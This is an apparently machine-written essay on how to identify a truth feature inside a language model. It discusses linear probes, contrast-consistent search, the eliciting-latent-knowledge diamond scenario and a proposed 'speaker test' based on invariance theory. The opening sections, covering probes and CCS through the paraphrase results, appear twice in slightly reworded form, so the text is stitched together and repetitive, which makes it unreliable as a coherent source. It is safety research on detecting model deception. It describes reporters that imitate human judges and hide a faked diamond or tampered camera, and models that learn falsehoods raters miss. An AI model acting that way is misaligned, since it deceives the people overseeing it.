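# Testing whether a model's truth feature stays fixed when the speaker, persona or audience changes

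## Why several features inside a model can look like truth

The speaker test is a proposed way to find out which quantity inside a language model represents truth. A researcher attributes the same claim to different speakers, or has the model play different characters or address different audiences, and looks for the quantity whose value stays the same. The test looks inside the model because its output is an unreliable guide to what it has learned. Training on human writing teaches a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it to produce falsehoods that the raters don't catch. Measuring the model's internal quantities might avoid both problems. But a model predicts human text better if it computes both what people believe and what is true, and researchers can easily confuse the two.

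### Activations, features and probes

The claim "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed. When a language model processes it, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each word or piece of a word. These numbers are the model's activations. Each list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a quantity that someone can read from that point, often how far it lies along some direction. A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from the activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

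Researchers usually train a truth probe by collecting claims known to be true or false, recording the model's activations for each, and adjusting the probe's weights until true claims score near 1 and false ones near 0. This works well enough that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from the premise that truth value is linearly readable. The same paper cites Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They also found that truth takes up two dimensions of the activation space, so calling it a "direction" is a convenient simplification.

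Suppose the finished probe gives "Bats are blind" a score of 0.9. The model may have absorbed the misconception, or it may correctly represent the claim as false while the probe reads a different quantity, such as whether people believe the claim. If popular belief and the facts agreed on every training claim, as they do for "Paris is in France", the labels fit both quantities equally well.

A candidate is a feature that behaves enough like truth to be mistaken for it. The truth feature is the candidate that tracks whether a claim is true, as far as the model can tell, so when the model is wrong about a claim, its truth feature is wrong too. A belief feature tracks whether some person or group believes the claim.

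There is decent evidence that one model can represent both what a character believes and what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, false-belief stories. In a typical false-belief story, someone moves a boy's chocolate to another cupboard while he is away. Linear probes could read the character's belief and the real state of the world separately, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed how the models did on such tasks. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) suggests a different arrangement. In one of its experiments on Qwen2.5 models, a single text gives the colour a character believes an object has and the colour it really has, and separate questions ask for each. If the title's claim is right, belief and reality need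 not have two separate, fixed directions, because the model may route either one through the same place, depending on the question. Colours are not truth values, but this is a reason not to assume that a model keeps a separate feature for each kind of truth.

### Searching for truth without labels

A truth feature would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, and so cannot label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on a property that truth has and most features lack: a claim and its negation have opposite truth values.

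For each yes-no question, the researcher writes out both answers to make a contrast pair, such as "Are bats blind? Yes" and "Are bats blind? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at the end of each. A probe could easily separate these activations by whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", rather than by which answer is right. Normalisation is meant to remove that difference. The researcher subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. The remaining difference within a pair should mostly reflect which answer is right.

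A linear probe then turns the normalised activations into two numbers, $p^+$ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ for the "No" text. The researcher fits the probe's weights by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could minimize this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything. The second term, for confidence, penalizes that solution because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a confidence loss of 0.25 on every pair. A probe could minimize the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for everything, but the consistency term would then be 1.

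The formula uses no labels and doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because flipping all the outputs of a perfectly consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test answers and reported the better one. In practice, a few trusted labels (true/false labels that people can give reliably) would settle which end means "true".

The results surprised people at the time. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS got 71.2 percent of answers right on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, got 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labels got 83.7. Burns and colleagues also put a string of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. CCS therefore seemed to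 detect knowledge stored in the model rather than the answer it was about to output. But a footnote reports that a prefix of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect, so the direct answers may have become less accurate because the prompt looked odd, not because it contained falsehoods.

But does the loss pick out truth? Here are three imaginary features on the bat question.

| Feature | $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Loss |
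|---|---|---|---|
| Whether bats are blind | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Whether most people think so | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The view of someone with no idea | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The loss penalises ignorance but not error, because anyone who firmly believes that bats are blind also firmly rejects the opposite. Confident, coherent false beliefs therefore satisfy both terms of the loss as well as true ones do. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy them.

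Kaarel Hänni described the pattern behind CCS, which is to write down the relations that a concept must satisfy and then search the model for a feature that satisfies them. This works only to the extent that other features don't satisfy the same relations. Hänni's own example of searching for a model's preferences has this problem, because ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity would satisfy the relations that preferences must satisfy.

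One could require a probe to satisfy more relations. EleutherAI, a research group, tried paraphrase invariance, which requires a probe to give the same value to different wordings of one claim. The gains were small. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best settings averaged 0.648, against 0.63 for a simple probe built from labels and 0.611 for a method related to CCS. I think even a large gain from such a criterion would not have helped tell truth from belief, because someone who believes that bats are blind will usually also agree that bats cannot see. To help with that, an added relation would have to hold for truth but not for beliefs.

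## Why several features inside a model can look like truth

The speaker test is a proposed way to find which quantity inside a language model represents truth. A researcher attributes the same claim to different speakers, or has the model play different characters or address different audiences, and selects the quantity whose value doesn't change. Researchers look inside the model because its output is an unreliable guide to what it has learned. Training on human writing teaches a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it to produce falsehoods that the raters don't catch. Measuring an internal quantity might avoid both problems. But a model predicts human text better if it computes both what is true and what people believe, and the two are easy to confuse.

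### Activations, features and probes

Many people believe the false claim "Bats are blind". When a language model processes this sentence, each of its layers represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space, and a feature is a quantity that can be computed from that point, often how far it lies along some direction. A probe is a small classifier that computes a feature from the activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

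Researchers usually build a truth probe by collecting claims known to be true or false, recording the model's activations for each, and adjusting the probe's weights until true claims score near 1 and false ones near 0. This works well enough that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from the premise that truth value is linearly readable. But the paper also cites Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's finding that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They also found that truth takes up two dimensions of the space rather than one, so calling it a "direction" is a convenient simplification.

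Suppose the finished probe gives "Bats are blind" a score of 0.9. The model may have learned the misconception, or it may correctly represent the claim as false while the probe measures something else, such as whether people believe it. If popular belief matched the facts in every training claim, as it does for "Paris is in France", the labels would fit either quantity equally well.

A candidate is a feature that behaves enough like truth for a researcher to mistake it for truth. The truth feature is the candidate that tracks whether a claim is true, within the limits of the model's knowledge. If the model is wrong about bats, its truth feature will be too. A belief feature tracks whether some person or group believes the claim.

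There is decent evidence that one model can represent both what a character believes and what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, false-belief stories. In a typical story of this kind, someone moves a boy's chocolate to another cupboard while he is away. Linear probes could read the character's belief and the real state of the world separately, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on such tasks. In one experiment on Qwen2.5 models in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a text gives both the colour a character believes an object has and its real colour, and separate questions ask for each. If the title's claim is right, the model may route either belief or reality through the same place,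 depending on the question. The experiment tested colours rather than truth values, but it is a reason not to assume that belief and reality each have their own fixed direction.

### Searching for truth without labels

A truth feature would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, but those questions have no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values, a property that most other features lack.

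For each yes-no question, the researcher writes out both answers to make a contrast pair, such as "Are bats blind? Yes" and "Are bats blind? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the end of each. These activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could easily learn that difference instead of truth. Normalisation should remove it. The researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. The remaining difference within a pair should mostly reflect which answer is right.

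A linear probe then turns the normalised activations into two numbers, $p^+$ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ for the "No" text. The researcher fits the probe's weights by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could minimize this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything. The second term, for confidence, penalizes this because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. For a probe that always outputs 0.5, it is 0.25 on every pair. A probe could minimize the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for everything, but the consistency term would then be 1.

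The formula uses no labels, and nothing in it fixes which end of the scale means "true". Flipping all the outputs of a perfectly consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test answers and reported the better one. In practice, a few true/false labels that people can give reliably would show which reading is right.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS got 71.2 percent of answers right on average. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias towards one answer, got 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labels got 83.7. Burns and colleagues also put a string of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. The accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. CCS therefore seems to detect what the model knows rather than what it is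 about to output, though a footnote weakens this evidence somewhat. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the direct answers may have suffered from the unusual prompt rather than the falsehoods in it.

But does the loss pick out truth? Here are three imaginary features on the bat question.

| Feature | $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether bats are blind | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
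| Whether most people think so | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The view of someone with no idea | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The loss penalises ignorance but not confident, coherent error. Someone who firmly believes that bats are blind also firmly rejects the opposite, so their beliefs satisfy both terms of the loss as well as the facts do. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy both terms.

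Kaarel Hänni described the approach behind CCS as writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy, then searching the model for a feature that satisfies them. The approach is less reliable when other features could satisfy the same relations. Hänni's own example of searching for a model's preferences has this problem, because ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity would satisfy the relations that preferences must satisfy.

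One could add more relations, such as paraphrase invariance, which requires a probe to give the same value to different wordings of one claim. EleutherAI, a research group, tried this and found small gains. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best settings averaged 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple probe built from labels and 0.611 for a close relative of CCS. Even a large gain would not have separated truth from belief, because someone who believes that bats are blind will usually also agree that bats cannot see. To help separate them, an added relation must be one that truth satisfies and beliefs violate.

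Label-free methods do pick out the wrong property in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of them on political claims that differ in both truth and leaning. Most of the methods sorted the claims by leaning, which was more prominent, even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. When they mixed maths solutions with political opinions, one method that feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples marked every liberal answer correct, which is roughly what would happen if it mistook a belief feature for truth.

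### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the same ambiguity a year before CCS, using a story about a diamond. An AI system runs a vault full of sensors and traps. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. Because the system predicted that video correctly, it must have taken the swap or tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out.

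The obvious attempt is to attach a second output, a "reporter", which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two very different reporters would pass this training with a perfect score:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's internal account of the room and puts it into human terms.
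- The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The translator answers "no" when shown a convincing fake, while the simulator answers "yes". The training scenes don't distinguish between the two, and if the human labellers make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

The problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it and shows that developers can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. However, people don't have correct feedback to give on the hard questions.

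A probe meant to find truth can instead find a feature that tracks what someone believes, much as a reporter meant to answer truthfully can instead learn to simulate a human's answers. Christiano and colleagues had a more ambitious goal than Burns. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, whatever the predictor looks like inside, while Burns was willing to rely on a guess about how networks turn out in practice.

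### A few bits short of the truth

The bet consisted of a series of hypotheses about a future model that knows more than people do. Burns accepted that CCS might find "what a human would say" but argued that the damage would be limited.

The first hypothesis is that such a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. On a random question, it may be useful to compute whether an answer is right and whether a person would accept it, but it is rarely useful to compute whether a particular celebrity would accept it unless the prompt mentions that celebrity.

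The second is that researchers can list these features by running something like CCS, then running it again to find another low-loss feature uncorrelated with the one already found, and so on. But people are right about most everyday matters, so a truth feature and a popular-belief feature should correlate strongly on ordinary claims, and a search that requires no correlation could miss one of them.

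The third hypothesis is that the list of features that look like truth includes the truth feature itself. Burns's reason was that a very good predictor, shown a run of correct answers to hard questions, should predict more correct answers, so computing which answers are correct would be useful. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might instead represent something like "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it. If the list doesn't include truth, a method that eliminates candidates until one remains will select whichever feature best imitates it.

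If all three hold, identifying the right feature takes very little more information. Each yes-or-no fact about that feature is one bit and can halve the list of candidates, so three bits can pick one out of eight. Burns imagined needing between one and three bits, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

A simple construction challenges the first hypothesis. Suppose a model stores $d$ independent facts, each on its own axis, with $+1$ if the text asserts the fact and $-1$ if it denies it. Any choice of signs for the axes defines a direction that gives each claim and its negation opposite values. There are $2^d$ such choices, and only one matches the truth on every fact. Real networks are surely messier, but they may well store facts in groups, such as claims that one political party believes and the other doesn't, and the number of sign patterns grows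 exponentially with the number of groups too. It seems right that most of these directions are not features the model computes or uses, and that its parameters limit how many such features it can have. That defends the hypothesis, but the CCS loss has no term for whether the model uses a direction, so the search can still return one that it doesn't use.

### The speaker test and its parts

The missing bits could come from questions that no human can answer, as Burns suggested, because a human-belief feature ought to be noncommittal on them. The speaker test is another possible source, since whether bats are blind does not depend on who is talking. A researcher places each claim in several prompts that differ only in the speaker who asserts it, the persona (a character that the prompt or training has the model play) or the audience, and reads every candidate feature in every prompt. The researcher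 discards features whose value for a given claim shifts between prompts and keeps the one that stays fixed. That feature must also still separate one claim from another, because a feature that gives 0.7 to everything would stay fixed too.

This form of the test combines several lines of work, and as of late 2026 no published study appears to use all of it to choose among candidates. EleutherAI's paraphrase criterion has the right mathematical form, because it penalizes variation in a value within one claim, but it varies the wording and not the speaker. The benchmark EleutherAI used, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), does vary something like a speaker. Its models err systematically when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice". However, that paper uses stability across the two names to grade a finished probe, not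 to choose among candidates.

The most closely related paper is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which tracks truth probes while the model takes on historical personas. Its main comparison is between statements that have the same truth value today and differ only in whether the persona would endorse them. For example, with Darwin as the persona, it compares the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light with the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both are false, but Darwin would have accepted only the first. The paper tests how a truth probe responds to this difference, which is a separate question from which of several candidate features should be called the truth feature.

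Three other papers combine probes with personas. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) checks whether probes still recover what the ordinary assistant would answer while the model plays a character who contradicts it. It drops every question the assistant gets wrong, so truth and the assistant's own belief coincide in all its data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses personas to build probe directions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares truth probes under liberal and conservative personas in eight models. It chooses which layer to read in each model by accuracy on ordinary statements, averaged over the personas, and does not use the controversial statements in that choice.

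## What each candidate feature should do when the speaker changes

The speaker test can help only if truth and its imitators behave differently when the speaker changes. Write $f(c, s)$ for the value of a candidate feature when the prompt contains the claim $c$ and the speaker $s$. "Speaker" is shorthand for whatever the researcher changes, which may be the person asserting the claim, the character the model plays or the audience. The candidates are then:

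- $T(c)$, whether the claim is true. It depends on the claim alone.
- $B(c, s)$, whether the speaker believes the claim. This is a speaker-following feature, because the believer is whoever the prompt names.
- $P(c)$, whether most people believe it, and $L(c)$, whether the people who label the data believe it. These are fixed-believer features, because the believer stays the same whatever the prompt says.
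- $I(c)$, whether an idealised informed human would believe it, meaning an imagined person with all the relevant evidence, ample time and no bias. This is a fixed-believer feature too.

$T(c)$ means truth as far as the model can tell, which nobody can observe directly. The nearest observable thing is what *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* calls default belief, the stance the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper checks consistency by sampling five answers to each question. But an assistant that learned from human ratings to repeat a popular error could well repeat it all five times. A feature that tracks default belief is therefore another fixed-believer feature, with the assistant as the believer.

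These distinctions matter only if models compute more than one of these quantities. The false-belief experiment mentioned earlier, from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), is evidence for two of them. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version is followed by a statement about which milk is in the pitcher, so the data include all four combinations of whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it. Linear probes on many of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words, could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were more than 80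 percent accurate.

Zhu and colleagues describe the perspective that differs from Noor's both as an all-knowing spectator's and as the model's own. Which description they used didn't matter for their purposes. "The pitcher contains almond milk" is true exactly when an all-knowing spectator would believe it, so the same labels fit both $T(c)$ and something very like $I(c)$.

### Four claims and two speakers

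Suppose Ana is a zoologist and Ben believes several myths about animals, which most people also believe. In the table, 1 means true or believed and 0 means false or disbelieved. Each cell gives the feature's value when Ana is the speaker, then its value when Ben is.

| Claim | Truth $T(c)$ | Speaker's belief $B(c, s)$ | Popular opinion $P(c)$ | Informed human $I(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales breathe air | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
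| Goldfish can remember things for months | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bats are blind | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Spiders have six legs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Researchers can tell which candidate they have found only from the contested claims, those about goldfish and bats. The claims about whales and spiders just confirm that a feature is not stuck at one value.

Researchers often train truth probes on data that contains no contested claims. *Persona Perspectives* built a set of 9,192 statements from Wikipedia articles, on matters such as the genre of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, after screening out articles on controversial subjects. It held out about a fifth of the statements for testing and used the rest to develop its probes. When the model then played a liberal or a conservative, the probes' ratings of controversial statements slanted towards the persona's politics. Screening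 out controversial subjects is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it meant the training data could not rule out a feature that behaves this way.

It helps to test both contested claims that Ben believes and contested claims that he rejects. Suppose that putting Ben's name in the prompt adds 0.2 to a truth feature's value for every claim, for some reason unrelated to belief. A researcher who tested only myths that Ben believes would see the values rise and might conclude that the feature tracks his beliefs. Adding the goldfish claim distinguishes the two explanations, because a constant shift would raise the values for both claims, while a feature that tracks Ben's beliefs would rise for the bat claim and fall for the goldfish claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a shift of this kind, in which chat formatting moves a probe's baseline, and reports contrasts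 between groups of statements rather than raw scores.

The same paper has a full-sized version of the table. Each of its 15 main personas has 120 statements in each of four categories: true and accepted in the persona's era, true but rejected, false but believed, and false and rejected. The paper mainly compares false statements the persona would have endorsed with false statements the persona would not have endorsed, which is like comparing Ben's value for the bats with his value for the spiders. Such statements may differ in other ways, so the researchers matched them by topic. The speaker test instead compares the two numbers within a cell, where only the speaker differs.

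The dataset also includes modern facts that the persona could not have known. A model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA, so it is unclear whether $B(c, s)$ for a claim about DNA should be near 0.5, because the persona has no view, or near 0, because the persona does not accept the claim. Claims like these make poor test items unless the researcher decides beforehand how a belief feature should treat them.

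In the table, two of the four claims get $B(c, s) = 1$ and two get 0 with each speaker, so the average is 0.5 for both Ana and Ben. Comparing only the overall distributions would therefore show no change, even though the feature flipped on half the claims. The values have to be compared claim by claim to detect these flips.

### Why popular opinion passes

The values in the columns for truth, popular opinion and the informed human are the same for Ana and Ben. The speaker test removes only features that follow the speaker. Any feature whose formula does not contain $s$ passes, however many speakers are tested.

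Some features that the test might seem designed to catch still pass it. Popular opinion passes even though it is wrong about both goldfish and bats. The human simulator from the diamond story also passes, as long as it always simulates the same people. So do irrelevant features, such as whether the claim mentions an animal. The requirement behind CCS, that a claim and its negation get opposite values, rules out the animal feature because "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind" both mention an animal, but it does not rule out popular opinion.

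A mixture of features that pass the speaker test also passes it. For example, the average of $T(c)$ and $P(c)$ is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the four claims, whoever is speaking. The earlier construction with $d$ independent facts is an extreme case. Each of its $2^d$ sign patterns assigns values based only on the fact, so all of them pass both the negation requirement and the speaker test, but only one matches the truth.

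Other evidence can rule out some of these features. If someone can reliably label "Bats are blind" as false, that label is evidence against the popular-opinion feature. No label is evidence against $L(c)$, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes, as the human simulator does. The informed human is even harder to rule out, because $I(c)$ matches $T(c)$ in every row and would also match any correct label.

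It can be impossible to tell from a single prompt whether a feature follows the speaker. If the prompt attributes the claim to "most people", then $B(c, s)$ and $P(c)$ have the same value for every claim. They differ only when the prompt names someone else, and the test then discards $B(c, s)$ and keeps $P(c)$.

### Invariance picks out a class

Work on machine learning has reached the same conclusion more generally. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied predictors that should ignore some aspect of a text. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should not change its answer when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". In the terms of the speaker test, let $X(s)$ be the prompt with speaker $s$ and everything else held fixed. A feature is counterfactually invariant if

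$$f(X(s)) = f(X(s')) \quad \text{for all speakers } s \text{ and } s'.$$

They proved that, when $s$ takes discrete values, as named speakers do, the text has a part that $s$ does not affect, and a predictor is invariant if and only if it depends on that part alone. The "if" direction weakens the speaker test, because *every* function of the unaffected part passes, whatever that function tracks.

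Veitch and colleagues also point out that matching distributions is a weaker condition than matching values item by item, so a feature can meet the first and fail the second, as in the table. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes (2023) showed that statistical independence does not limit how badly a predictor can fail the item-by-item condition. Most datasets contain only one version of each text, so researchers who use them can only check the weaker condition. In the speaker test, the researcher can write the same claim for both speakers and compare the values directly.

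What happens if a researcher searches for something invariant, instead of checking features one at a time? von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, answered this for images. A common way to train a vision network without labels is to make two versions of each image, for instance by cropping it or distorting its colours, and to train the network to represent both versions alike. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as whatever stays the same across versions and style as whatever may change. Their main theorem concerns a network $g$ that minimises

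$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the two versions. The first term penalises any difference between their representations. A network could make it zero by mapping every image to the same point, so the second term rewards entropy $H$, which is high when the outputs are spread out.

With unlimited data, a known number of content variables, some chance of change in every style variable and a few smoothness conditions, the network recovers all of the content and none of the style. But it recovers the content only as a block. If $k$ is the true content, the network's output is $h(k)$ for some unknown invertible function $h$. Suppose the content consisted of $T$ and $P$. The network might output $T + P$ as one number and $T - P$ as another, and nothing in the training objective would favour an output with truth on its own. A better proof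 could not remove this ambiguity, since any function of things that stay fixed also stays fixed. (The theorem assumes continuous quantities, which true and false are not, but this argument doesn't depend on that.)

In one of their experiments, they rendered images of seven kinds of object with varying positions, rotations and colours, and trained a network using small crops as the only change to the images. The network's representation encoded the background colour perfectly, but a linear classifier could identify the object from that representation only 14 percent of the time, which is chance level for seven kinds. Cropping a picture does not change the kind of object in it, so in theory the representation should have kept that information, but it kept the background colour instead, which cropping also leaves unchanged. When the researchers distorted the colours as well, the background colour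 almost disappeared from the representation and accuracy on the object rose to 100 percent.

The remedy was to vary the unwanted quantity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines what counts as content. Changing the speaker leaves both truth and popular opinion fixed, so both count as content. No choice of speakers will change this, because what most people think about bats doesn't depend on whether Ana or Ben is talking.

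These theorems also require the changing part to change visibly. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) derives 30 existing results from one framework. One of its conditions is that anything depending on the changing part must break the invariance. Without this condition, the fixed part cannot be identified. So the speakers in the speaker test must disagree about the claims. If Ana and Ben agreed about everything, $B(c, s)$ would pass the test along with the other candidates.

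The truth feature could fail the speaker test even though it ought to pass. In the image experiments, people choose the augmentations, so they can keep the content fixed. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a review, notes that when the two versions are simply given, fixed content becomes a hypothesis that someone has to argue for case by case. The speaker test falls somewhere between these two cases. The researcher writes the prompts, and whether bats are blind doesn't depend on Ben. But the theorems also assume that the same process turns content and style into both versions, and a persona may change how the model encodes the claim. *Persona Perspectives* found that political personas rearrange the geometric relations between concepts inside a model.

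### How many speakers

A feature may track only one aspect of the speaker, such as what the speaker's party believes. Ana and Ben disagree about animals, but if they vote for the same party, this feature would stay fixed when the speaker changes from Ana to Ben. To detect this, the researcher needs a third speaker who votes for a different party.

A rough calculation shows how the number can grow. Describe each speaker by a list of $k$ numbers, $v(s)$, for things like politics, religion and education. Suppose that a candidate's value on some claim is $T(c) + w \cdot v(s)$, where the weights $w$ determine which aspects of the speaker leak in. The value stays the same for all $n$ speakers if

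$$w \cdot \left[v(s_i) - v(s_1)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 2, \ldots, n.$$

This gives $n - 1$ equations for $k$ unknown weights. With ten aspects and three speakers, the test misses eight independent ways of leaking. Ruling them all out takes eleven speakers who differ in suitably varied ways.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a similar threshold for Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced this method for training on data from several environments, such as medical scans from several hospitals. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, because such features may also work in a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while $d_e$ others relate to it differently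 in each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, a classifier that uses the unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the right one, so IRM selects it instead.

That threshold is a limit of IRM and similar methods, so it shouldn't be read as a required number of speakers. Other ways of using invariance can need fewer environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, despite a theorem that requires many more. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for the same linear model that needs only two environments, provided that the unstable features vary by different amounts in them. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives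 another algorithm for which, under fairly special assumptions, the required number of environments grows more slowly than the number of unstable features.

The speaker test also differs from IRM in what it holds fixed. Yao and colleagues class IRM as requiring the same prediction error across environments, whereas methods that use paired versions of an item require the same value for each version. The speaker test is of the second type. Each contested claim provides its own comparison between Ana and Ben, so extra claims can partly substitute for extra speakers. The number of candidates searched also matters. If a researcher has five candidates and one of them tracks everything the speaker believes, a single contested claim and two speakers could expose it. If an algorithm can choose any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, as when EleutherAI optimised for stability across paraphrases,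 it has far more chances to find one that happens not to change for the speakers it was given.

Unlike the speaker test, IRM also uses labels. These exclude irrelevant invariant features, such as whether a claim mentions an animal, because such features don't help predict whether the claim is true. Adding human labels to the speaker test would exclude them too, but the invariant feature that best predicts those labels is $L(c)$.

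Rosenfeld and colleagues' most worrying result for the speaker test is probably one about non-linear features. They constructed a predictor that matches the right one on almost all the training data. It uses only the stable features close to the training environments, and all the features further away. It gets almost everything wrong in a sufficiently different environment where the unstable features' relation to the label is reversed. A feature inside a language model could in principle behave the same way, staying fixed for every speaker in the test but following the speaker once a prompt names someone unlike any of them. To rule this out, the test speakers would have to roughly cover the range of people and characters that might come up when the model is used.

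## Choosing the claims and changing the speaker, persona or audience

A prompt can have Ben assert the claim, attribute a belief to him, have the model play him, or make him the user. Each of these changes something besides the speaker, and a truth feature may respond to that other change. If the feature's value differs between Ana's prompt and Ben's, a researcher therefore needs to know what else differed between the prompts.

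### Four ways to bring in a speaker

Each prompt in the table continues with the test sentence "Bats are blind", and the researcher reads every candidate feature at the end of that sentence. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation starts.

| Form | Example | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Ben says that bats are blind." | The evidence about bats, and how expected the text is |
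| Belief report | "Ben believes that bats are blind." | The evidence, and perhaps which question the model works on |
| Persona | A system prompt: "You are Ben, who trusts old sayings about animals. Stay in character." | The model's instructions |
| Described user | "I'm Ben, and I've always thought that bats are blind." | The evidence, and whom the answer might please |

The test sentence stands on its own because a longer sentence like "Ben says that bats are blind" is true whenever Ben makes that claim, whether or not bats are blind. A probe that read the end of the longer sentence could score it near 1 just because Ben made the claim.

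The test requires Ana and Ben to disagree. Assertions and belief reports specify what the speaker believes, so one of the two has to deny the claim. A persona prompt can leave the belief unstated, so the model has to infer it from Ben's character.

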